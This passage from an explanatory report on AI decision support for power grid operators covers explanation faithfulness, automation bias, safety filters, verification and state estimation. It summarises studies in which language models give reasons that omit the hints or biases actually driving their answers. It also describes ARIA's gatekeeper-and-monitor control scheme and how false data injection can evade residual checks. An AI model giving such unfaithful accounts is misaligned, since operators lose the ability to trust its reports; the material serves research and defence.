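The explanation can also get the physics wrong. According to one of the study's model explanations, a capacitor bank at point 24 would support the low voltage at point 17. The study describes point 24 as downstream of point 17, but in the standard version of this test network the two points are on separate branches that divide near the substation, so the capacitor would do little to raise the voltage at point 17. A regulator or a new recruit might miss this error, though an operator who knew the network would notice it.

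### Are a language model's stated reasons its real ones?

Operators can also ask language models that advise control rooms, such as the assistants described earlier, to explain their suggestions. Research on general-purpose models gives little reason to accept these explanations without checking them.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always labelled A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across a set of reasoning tasks. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, and instead gave ordinary-sounding arguments for whichever answer the model had picked.

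The long reasoning that newer models write before they answer can omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail does not indicate more honest reasoning. These rates may not hold for later models.

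Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps a model used to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

An assistant might recommend refusing a request to take a line out of service and cite a conflict with another outage, when the recommendation actually depended on the request's position in the list. Staff can test for this by moving the request and running the assistant again, and they can check the outage schedule for the cited conflict. Neither check requires them to trust the explanation. The written reasoning is still useful as a list of claims to check, and it sometimes reveals a bad reason.

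### How much time an operator has

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe the deadline for a grid decision as the last time to decide:

last time to decide = moment the action must take effect − time the action needs

Suppose an overload alarm sounds at 14:00, the protection will disconnect the line at 14:10, and a plant needs six minutes to change its output. The operator has until 14:04 to decide. On railways, Mussi and colleagues report that accidents and technical failures often require a decision within minutes, while rerouting around an obstruction may allow a few hours.

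Software uses very little of the four minutes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant that produces its recommendations in less than three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator. The explanations in *XRL-LLM* average 61 words, which take about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The operator would spend most of the time comparing the explanation with the displays, considering alternatives and telephoning a plant or a neighbouring control room.

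An operator has no time to read an explanation during a fast collapse. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took 27 seconds, and reading a 61-word explanation would have taken more than half of that. Explanations of events this fast are for investigators, and safety depends on what engineers did beforehand.

The 2023 assistant also projects how each action is likely to affect the grid, which helps an operator with only a few minutes decide whether to accept it. A Shapley breakdown shows which inputs influenced the proposal, but a proposal can rest on sensible inputs and still overload a line. Air traffic researchers have begun asking controllers what they want from automation. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held workshops with expert controllers on when automation should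 take over a task and how selective its explanations should be. Their proposed display gives short reasons that a controller can act on.

### Automation bias and lost practice

People who work with a usually reliable aid tend to rely on it even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice.

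*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid as well as instruments that were always right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

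Operators have a reason beyond laziness to accept recommendations without checking them. If an assistant gives 50 recommendations a shift and 49 are right, an operator who accepts them all will usually be right and will save a lot of work. Careful checking helps only with the one that is wrong, and nothing distinguishes it from the others.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, described a deeper difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Operators then watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and their skill in running the plant by hand fades without use. An operator who takes over in an emergency therefore needs more skill than before automation and has had less practice.

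Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the person can't repeat the calculation in time to check it. At best they can judge whether the result looks acceptable. An explanation may help with that judgement, but it doesn't replace the practice operators lose when the computer decides. They still need regular simulator sessions or shifts in which they work without the aid.

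### The alarm failure of August 2003

Operators also need to know whether the information in front of them is current. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout that began in northern Ohio. According to the final report of the joint US–Canadian task force (2004), much of the delay in responding arose in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility.

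FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14 without alerting the operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. By 14:54 both servers that ran the alarms had failed. Computer staff restarted them by 15:08, but this did not restore the alarms, and the staff did not ask the control room whether it had.

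Three major lines then sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators kept discounting telephone calls that contradicted their screens, and took more than an hour to realise that their alarms had failed. The regional coordinator could not correct them because its model of the grid was out of service for much of the afternoon. The uncontrolled cascade began soon after 16:05. The task force judged that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then might have prevented it.

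No learned software was involved, but an AI assistant given the same stale data would have made the situation worse. It might have recommended no action and faithfully explained that every line was loaded below 0.8. Shapley values divide a model's output among the inputs it received, but they don't show whether those inputs are 40 minutes old. A display can guard against this by showing the age of each measurement and raising a separate alarm when the alarm software stops sending a regular signal.

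### Do explanations improve decisions?

A good test of explanations has to include wrong recommendations. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Adding explanations raises the number of right recommendations that operators accept from 72 to 81, and the number of wrong ones from 4 to 6. A supplier could present the rise in total acceptance from 76 to 87 as a success, but operators are also accepting 50% more wrong recommendations. If one wrong switching action can black out a city, the explanations may do more harm than good.

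Experiments with lay people suggest that explanations, and even readable models, can make people less likely to catch an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. People with explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only how confident the AI was. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

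In a thesis based on experiments with lay users, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people rely too heavily on AI recommendations, especially when the decision is hard and after repeated use. Both conditions apply in a control room where staff use the same tool every day and need it most in difficult situations. Zhang describes earlier results on explanations as mixed. Explaining where a system is weak may work better than justifying each decision. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which explaining a system's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a dynamic control task.

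Trained operators may behave differently, as some evidence from air traffic control hints. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024) comes from a project that tested a tool for resolving aircraft conflicts on 10 expert controllers and 11 students, with three levels of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026) combined brain measurements with questionnaires on workload, acceptance and willingness to use such a tool. The less experienced participants reported a greater effect from the explanations than the experts did. This doesn't show that they made better decisions, though, and inexperienced users are also the least able to spot a bad explanation.

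Some control-room experiments can't isolate the effect of an explanation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared two groups of participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant, one with AI support and one without. The AI group received the likely cause of a failure, sometimes before the alarm, along with the steps for dealing with it. If that group did better, the reason could be the stated cause, the earlier warning or the instructions.

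### A test with eight grid operators

The closest evidence from a grid comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions, which the Dutch–German system operator TenneT has deployed in a control room. GridOptions uses optimisation to find switching plans that would relieve congestion over the next 24 hours. It gives the operator several plans rather than one recommendation, and shows the line loadings that each would produce.

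The study took place in the control room with all eight senior operators who use the tool. Each did 11 small tasks. Four completed every task unaided, two needed help only at the end, and two needed help more often. Their average score was 90 out of 100. They averaged 69 on a questionnaire about trust in AI. Three of them, including two chosen because they had done very well, then used the tool freely and rated it 92 for usability and effectively 0 for workload.

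The study shows that operators can use the tool and don't mind doing so. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether operators decide better with the tool, and none of the tool's plans were poor, so it can't show whether they would notice bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues suggest that later tests include poor advice and more stressful conditions. The operators were also planning for the next day, and the full procedure had 20 steps from opening the tool to viewing the exact switches, far more than anyone would follow with four minutes left.

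GridOptions follows an approach called evaluative AI, in which software offers evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues claim that this makes people less likely to rely on the software too much or too little. The idea is sensible, since an operator who has to choose between plans can't just press "accept". But in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) ran a behavioural experiment and found no significant improvement in decisions, partly because participants made little use of the evidence. Operators who know their grid may use the evidence more, but nobody has shown that they do.

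No published trial appears to compare grid operators' decisions with and without explanations. Of the AI4REALNET publications listed in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, only the TenneT study has a title that indicates a test with users. According to CORDIS, the project has drawn up an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, including procedures for measuring trust and workload.

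The small number of operators makes a trial harder but doesn't rule it out. Eight operators who each handled 40 simulated situations would make 320 decisions. Researchers could give each operator some recommendations alone, some with an explanation and some with a simulated outcome, and include wrong recommendations in each group. They would then measure how often the operators accepted right and wrong recommendations, and how long each decision took.

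### When many operators use AI

The explanations discussed so far are for the tool's own user. The RAND simulations described earlier raised the possibility that one company's AI could cause trouble for others. RAND's magazine account attributes the fall in performance to moves that other operators could not understand, but the working paper does not support that explanation.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for consumers. The players are market participants, and there are no overloaded lines or cascading failures. They take turns at random to change how much they produce or consume. A player with payoff u(a) from action a chooses it with a probability proportional to

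exp(T × u(a))

where a higher T favours the best action more strongly. A bad action is therefore unlikely but always possible.

In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from every possible action, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The number of AI players ranged from one of each type to twelve, with 50 runs of 1,000 turns at each level. A few AI players helped the system reach a good result faster. With many AI players, more runs fell into a much worse state and stayed there, because an AI player occasionally made a large bad move that the next players could not offset. Players without AI also made bad moves, but these were small enough for others to correct.

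The players in this model don't try to understand each other's moves, so better explanations would not have changed the result. The model also assumes that AI widens the range of actions without making bad ones rarer. Tapia and colleagues did not find the same decline when they instead let AI players act more often, suffer fewer communication failures or pick the best action more reliably.

Restricting AI players to small moves removed the instability, but total welfare was lower than in unrestricted runs with few AI players. It settled at about −970,000 in the model's units, compared with about −15,000 in those runs and −4.5 million in the bad state. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limits on what such systems may do, though their simulations test only the limits.

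## Enforcing and proving limits on a controller that cannot be read

Engineers can restrict what a controller does even if they cannot read it. They can put a separate check between the controller and the equipment, or prove before the controller enters service that its outputs stay within stated limits.

### The nearest allowed action

A safety filter takes the action that the controller proposes and sends the equipment the closest action that respects every limit. If ũ is the proposed action and u the action sent, the filter solves

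minimise (u − ũ)², subject to every predicted flow staying within its limit

Suppose a line carries 92 MW and its limit is 100. Each megawatt that a nearby battery discharges adds 0.5 MW to the line. The controller proposes a discharge of 30 MW, which would bring the line to 107 MW. The limit requires

92 + 0.5u ≤ 100

so u can be at most 16, and the filter sends 16 MW. It would have passed a proposal of 10 MW unchanged.

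On a larger grid, the filter has one such constraint for every line. Engineers can also add constraints on the flows that would follow each failure on the contingency list, so that the action respects the N-1 rule. Computers solve problems of this form quickly when the controls are continuous, like a battery's output. A switch is either open or closed, so a filter for switching has to search a list of actions instead.

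A controller trained without the filter may perform poorly once the filter is added, because it plans for 30 MW and gets 16. Donti therefore includes the correction in training, so the network learns from the results of the action actually sent. In one of Donti's examples, a network proposes a cheap dispatch for a grid model with 57 buses (connection points), and a correction step restores the power balance and enforces the limits. The corrected dispatch met every constraint, cost almost the same as a conventional solver's, and took 0.09 seconds to compute instead of 0.95.

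### What a filter depends on

The filter's prediction is only as accurate as its model of the grid. If each megawatt of discharge really adds 0.6 MW to the line, the permitted 16 MW brings the line to 101.6 MW. This factor changes whenever someone switches a nearby line, so the filter's model must match the grid's current layout.

The filter also needs accurate measurements. If the line is carrying 95 MW when the meter shows 92, the same 16 MW brings it to 103 MW, but the filter's log still shows the limit as respected. Anyone who can falsify the reading can get a dangerous action through a filter that is working correctly.

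Engineers can allow for modest errors with a margin. If the reading may be 1 MW too low and the factor may be as high as 0.6, the filter should require 93 + 0.6u ≤ 100, which permits about 11.7 MW of discharge. The margin reduces the permitted discharge by more than 4 MW even when the model and the meter are right.

A margin does not help if no safe action exists. Suppose an outage elsewhere pushes the line to 104 MW while the battery is idle. The battery would have to charge at 8 MW or more to relieve the line, which it cannot do if it is already full. The optimisation then has no solution, and the filter needs a fallback that engineers chose beforehand, such as reducing another plant's output and alerting the operator.

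A filter that looks only one step ahead can cause this situation. It might let the battery fill at 17:50, when no line is near its limit, even though only spare room in the battery could relieve the line at 18:00. To prevent this, engineers can require every action to leave at least one safe next action available. A common tool is the control barrier function, a formula that restricts how fast the system may approach a limit. Finding a good one for a large grid is much harder than checking the next five minutes.

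### A shield tested on simulated grids

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a filter, called a shield, on the switching actions that a neural policy proposes from the state of the grid. The shield simulates the next step and blocks the action if any line would be loaded above 98 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds wanted a hard check on the actions of their switching tree, which had briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit.

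Malik's main text describes a search for the safe action that differs from the proposed one in the fewest controls. But according to the appendix, the only possible actions were to disconnect one line or to do nothing, and a veto always meant doing nothing.

Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and tested them there with a line forced out of service. Malik then ran the same policies on a larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

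| Test and controller | Mean steps survived | Mean peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, outage: policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, outage: policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, outage: two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid: policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid: shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid: two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
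| Larger grid: two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After the outage, the shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the shield's threshold. The likely reason is that the shield had no safe action available. Its best option was to do nothing, and if the outage itself overloads a line, doing nothing leaves the line overloaded.

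Malik credits the good results in the third row to the hierarchy, in which an upper level chooses a general goal and a lower level carries it out. But the appendix describes the lower level as the shield itself, so it is unclear how this controller differs from the one in the second row. Results on the larger grid give little support to the claim that an ordinary policy is too fragile, because the ordinary policy survived every step there with almost the lowest peak loading.

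The experiment also lacks a do-nothing baseline. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's tests, a do-nothing controller kept what appears to be the same small grid running for 1,584 steps on average. Malik's unshielded policy averaged 164 steps out of 200 without any outage, so it may have been worse than no controller. The work is a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures, and its averages come from 20 or 30 episodes at most. It is more useful as an illustration of how a shield works than as evidence of how much one helps.

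An owner who logs every veto can see when a controller starts proposing unsafe actions more often, even if the filter stops all of them. For example, vetoes rose from 0.25 to 12.4 per episode when the two-level policy ran on an unfamiliar grid.

### Proving a limit before the controller runs

Verification covers all the situations in a stated range at once, before the grid meets any of them. Take a tiny network that sets a battery's discharge from the price:

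discharge = max(0, 0.5 × (price − 60))

The battery's limit is 40 MW, and the price can range from $0 to $150. In the worst case, a price of $150, the network sets the discharge to 45 MW, which is 5 MW over the limit. If the test data had no price above $130, the highest discharge in the tests would have been 35 MW, and nobody would have seen a violation.

The formula max(0, z) is the most common building block of neural networks, known as a ReLU. A real network has hundreds or thousands of them feeding into each other, and nobody can find the worst case by eye. A computer can, because each unit is always in one of two modes. It is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input z. Let b be 0 for off and 1 for on, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC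 Optimal Power Flow*, give the standard conditions for the unit's output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U b, y ≤ z − L(1 − b)

When b is 0, the first and third conditions force y to 0, and when b is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Once every b is fixed, the network is linear. The verifier looks for the input and the set of b's that produce the largest violation. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers. The answer is exact, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, and the solver may run out of time before it has ruled out enough of them.

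Bound propagation is faster but less precise. It works through the network layer by layer, computing the range of values each layer can produce. In the example, a price between 0 and 150 gives z a range of −30 to 45 and the discharge a range of 0 to 45. In a deep network the ranges grow too wide, because the method only partly accounts for which units rise and fall together. If the computed output range stays within the limit, the limit holds, even if that range is too wide. If not, the result is "unknown", and the program splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one.

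Either method yields a worst-case bound, a number ν such that no input in the stated range breaks the limit by more than ν. A bound of zero proves that the limit holds throughout that range. A positive bound does not settle whether any violation happens, because it may be larger than the worst actual violation. No bound covers inputs outside the range, so someone still has to choose a range that includes emergencies.

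### How large a network and grid

The mixed-integer method soon reaches its time limit. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), a commercial solver failed to finish the hardest test within an hour on a network with 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid, while bound propagation with splitting took 18 seconds. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) covered grids of up to 1,354 buses with a six-hour limit. Both papers used the simplified "DC" model of power flow, which leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power, so a proof in that model could not have ruled out a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal.

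Giraud and colleagues worked with the full equations for alternating current, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their neural networks, with three hidden layers of up to 250 units each, predict the cheapest safe operating point from the demand at each bus. In the stated range, every load can vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. To find a bound, the program uses the verifier to check whether a value of ν holds, then halves the remaining interval and repeats.

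On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 1 per cent of nominal voltage, but the proven bound was 5,300 per cent. No grid would reach such a voltage, so the figure mostly shows how loose the bounds were. The researchers then trained another network with a penalty on the bound. Its worst test violation was higher, at 5 per cent, but its proven bound fell to 35 per cent.

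That is still far too large for a real grid, where operators usually keep voltages within about 10 per cent of nominal. When Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, they mean that they proved a bound on how far each can be violated, and only some of the bounds are zero. On the 57-bus grid, for example, they proved that no line flow exceeds its limit. The new training took 42 per cent longer on the largest grid and made the predictions less consistent with actual demand. The match with reactive demand at individual buses fell from 82 to 72 per cent.

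A neural network that switches power lines is harder to verify because operators respond to what it does. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that decide which lines to turn off to reduce wildfire risk. Calculating the best switching plan exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, but a neural network can imitate that calculation almost instantly. To find how many customers could lose power as a result, their program searches for the demand and fire-risk inputs that make the network's switching do the most harm, assuming operators then adjust the power plants as well as possible.

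The search took about 30 seconds for the largest network, with nearly 10 million parameters. It found worse conditions than random testing had. In one case on the 118-bus grid, 42 per cent more load went unserved than in the worst of 100 random samples. On a 24-bus grid, the loss was 2.6 times as large.

This result is a lower bound on the worst case. A worse case may remain undiscovered, so the result can justify rejecting a network but not certifying one. Some of the lost load may also be intended, since the operator's settings trade power supply against fire risk. The study doesn't report how much load the exact plan would leave unserved under the same conditions, which is the comparison needed to separate the network's mistakes from this trade-off.

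Verifiers can be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Computers round numbers, so a case very close to a limit may count as a violation on one machine and not on another. The organisers changed their rules for 2026 because the old tolerance could count two contradictory answers as correct.

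### Controllers whose structure makes them stable

All of these proofs concern a single decision, but frequency and voltage control run continuously, and a series of individually acceptable actions can still make a grid swing further from normal. Engineers rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a number V that is zero when the system is at its target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall at every step, the system returns to the target.

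Let x be the deviation of the frequency in hertz, and suppose a controller's response π(x) changes it in each step according to

x_next = x − 0.5 π(x)

If V = x², where x is the frequency deviation, and the controller's response is s times x, then x_next = (1 − 0.5s)x, and V falls whenever s is between 0 and 4. With s at 1, a deviation of 0.2 hertz shrinks to 0.1 and V drops from 0.04 to 0.01. With s at 5, the controller overcorrects to −0.3 hertz, V rises to 0.09 and the next swing is larger still. A neural network may have a different s for every deviation, but as long as its structure keeps s between, say, 0.5 and 3.5, the frequency settles, even if nobody knows why the network produces a particular response.

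One way to build such a network is to make it monotone, so that a larger deviation always produces a larger correction. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes how researchers have used monotone networks to guarantee stability in frequency and voltage control, and notes that they are harder to train than ordinary ones. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), the controllers need to be monotone only as a group, which lets them use measurements from elsewhere on the grid. The researchers tested them with operating data from a university campus in San Diego.

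Donti's filter instead permits only actions that make V fall fast enough even under the worst disturbance that engineers planned for. The guarantee holds even for an untrained network with random weights. On a synthetic test system, learned controllers without the filter became unstable under the worst disturbances, while those with it remained stable. The filter adds computing time at every step.

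In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the stability condition into the training. Their microgrid has diesel generators and wind turbines, and the turbines can briefly release energy from their spinning rotors when the frequency drops. An optimisation program first works out the best response to each of many sampled disturbances. A neural network then learns to imitate these responses, while the training algorithm looks for a Lyapunov function that proves the network stable.

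The proof applies to a linear model with four variables: the generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and the speed of the turbine's rotor. It shows that the frequency returns to normal after a disturbance, but not how far it dips first. The limit on the dip comes only from the examples that the network imitated. Kamal and colleagues write in their abstract that the controller always keeps the frequency within its limits, but they report in their list of contributions only that the deviations stayed "close to" the limits in the detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid.

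### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a more general version of this approach with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan to require an AI system to prove that its output is safe before anyone used it.

The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the grid or other system behaves. A safety specification states which behaviour is acceptable. *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a cap on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a grid, the specification might state that a controller may raise the chance of an overloaded transformer in the next 24 hours by at most one in 10,000. The AI system must then supply a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, proving that its controller meets the specification within the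 world model. A gatekeeper checks the certificate and lets the controller through only if the proof holds.

The design relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI system that nobody trusts can search for the proof, while the checker stays small enough for people to trust. During operation, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model, and a backup controller takes over if they disagree.

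Oxford's SAGEflex project applies the idea to electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. Millions of these will join Britain's grid over the next decade, too many for one central program to dispatch. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device or group of devices learns its own policy. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, system operators and the companies that pool such devices have not adopted this method because it has no safety guarantees. The project is building a graded set of test problems and a platform for training and comparing controllers. It then aims to connect these to ARIA's gatekeeper.

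PSAL Oxford lists two results so far: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could support the grid's frequency by capping the power of their processors. Neither description mentions a controller that has passed a gatekeeper.

ARIA has meanwhile cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann says the plans changed because frontier AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, applications now focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. ARIA dropped a planned second call for physical systems such as grids, but is letting the first-phase projects finish and may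 extend a few of them.

The page still lists grid balancing among the possible demonstrations, and Ammann's thesis leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year. For now, a utility can't expect the programme to supply a verified grid controller. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the pace and spread of AI, not any failure of the grid work, so the change isn't evidence that the method fails on grids.

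### A proof about a model of the grid

These proofs cover only a model of the grid. The Lyapunov proof for the microgrid is valid, but the frequency still comes close to its limits in a more detailed simulation. In Spain, engineers could have proved a controller safe using a world model built from the official requirements for protection settings, but plants whose settings diverged from those requirements would still have disconnected.

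Supporters can reply that a proof lets people examine a specification, which may fit on a few pages, instead of a million weights that nobody can audit. Ammann accepts that trust then rests on the specifications and assumptions, and devotes part of the programme to helping people examine them. The specification for the Iberian schemes for disconnecting customers omitted high voltage. A proof that the schemes met it would still have been correct on the day of the blackout, so only someone who read the specification could have caught the omission.

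The reply works better for the specification than for the world model. A model of a national grid has thousands of elements, each with settings that someone may have entered wrongly or changed since. No one can check such a model by reading it, so engineers have to compare it with recordings from the real grid, and few recordings exist of the rare states that matter most.

A monitor catches some of the remaining errors. In the battery example, the filter predicts 100 MW on the line after a discharge of 16 MW. If the meter shows 103 MW, either the model or a measurement is wrong, and the monitor can switch control to the backup before the next action. The backup can be a simple rule that anyone can read, such as stopping the discharge whenever the line carries more than 95 MW. The backup also works only if the monitor switches to it while a safe action still exists.

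## Detecting false measurements

False measurements can cause errors in an interpretable controller as easily as in a neural network, because both act on the sensor data they receive. Control rooms therefore check measurements separately, mainly by comparing them with one another.

### Checking meters against one another

State estimation computes the most likely state of the grid from many imperfect measurements. The state consists of the size and angle of the voltage at every bus, and it determines every power flow. The angle is how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. Operators take more measurements than they need to calculate the state, which lets them check the readings against each other. For example, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 14-bus grid with 72 measurements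 and 27 unknowns.

The usual method, weighted least squares, chooses the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

Here z_i is the reading of meter i, h_i(x) is what that meter should read if the state is x, and σ_i is the meter's standard error, the typical size of its random errors. The gap that remains between z_i and h_i(x) at the chosen state is the residual. A meter with twice the standard error counts a quarter as much. If the readings depend linearly on the state, the solution is

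x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWz

where H holds the coefficients that link the state to the readings and W holds the weights 1/σ_i². With the full alternating-current equations, the software solves a linear approximation, updates the state and repeats until the answer settles.

Suppose three meters measure the same flow, each with a standard error of 1 MW, and read 100, 101 and 112 MW. The estimate is their average, 104.3 MW. The residuals are −4.3, −3.3 and 7.7, and their squares sum to 88.7. If the meters had only their normal random errors, this sum would exceed 9.2 only once in a hundred times, so the software raises an alarm. The threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors, and it depends on the number of surplus measurements, which is two in this example.

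To find the bad meter, the software divides each residual by its standard error, which is 0.82 MW here. This is less than 1 MW because each meter pulls the estimate towards its own reading. The absolute values of the results are 5.3, 4.1 and 9.4. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) gives 3 as the threshold for suspicion. All three meters exceed it because one bad reading moves the estimate away from the good ones, so the software flags only the meter with the largest value. It then removes that meter and estimates again, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes. The new estimate is 100.5 MW, and the squared residuals sum to 0.5, well below the threshold of 6.6 for one surplus measurement.

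With only two meters, reading 100 and 112 MW, the test would raise an alarm but could not identify which meter was wrong. With one meter, the residual would always be zero.

A test with a 99 per cent threshold produces false alarms in 1 per cent of runs. An estimator that runs every five minutes would raise about three a day even if nothing were wrong. The true number may be higher, because the test assumes that meter errors follow a bell curve, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) notes. A mistake in the grid model can also make good meters look bad, for instance if the software treats an open switch as closed.

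*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that the test cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another under the grid's equations, because they leave the residuals unchanged. Hoque and colleagues saw this in a simulated 118-bus grid, where J stayed at 417, below its alarm threshold of 539, even though the estimate of one angle was wrong by about 4 degrees.

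### Evidence from other sources

Other defences compare the readings with evidence that an intruder can't easily alter or predict.

A utility can secure a few meters independently by giving them their own communication links and encryption keys. An intruder in the main system can't change those readings, so any false data must be consistent with them to go undetected. If a secured meter shows 100 MW when the other readings imply 112 MW, the residual test can detect the conflict. Securing every meter would be expensive, so engineers look for a small set that is enough to determine the grid's state. The protection fails if the secured meters share a password or a maintenance computer with the rest.

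Conventional meter readings can also be checked against phasor measurement units. These units share a precise clock, usually from satellites, so they can measure voltage angles directly, while an estimator has to infer the angles from conventional meters. A false angle inferred from those meters would conflict with the measured one. Phasor units can also report up to 120 times a second, while conventional readings arrive every few seconds. But *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) warns that phasor units can themselves have large errors because of communication problems, faulty sensors or cyberattacks. A clock error also shifts the measured angle, by 18 degrees per millisecond on a 50-hertz grid.

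An operator can also make a small change to the grid, keep its timing secret, and check that its effect appears in the data. Suppose a battery raises its output by 2 MW at random moments, and each megawatt adds 0.5 MW to the flow on a nearby line. The line's meter should show a rise of 1 MW each time. If the meter's standard error is 1 MW, the difference between two readings has a standard error of 1.4 MW, so one attempt is weak evidence. Over 25 attempts, the standard error of the average falls to 0.28 MW, which makes a missing rise easy to detect. Old or invented readings would not show the rise. However, the method is slow and tests only the meters whose readings the battery affects.

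Hoque and colleagues checked for false measurements by predicting each new estimate from the recent trend and adding up the prediction errors, so that many small errors in one direction eventually raised an alarm. The method detected sudden changes almost at once but missed many gradual ones, because the forecast adapted to them.

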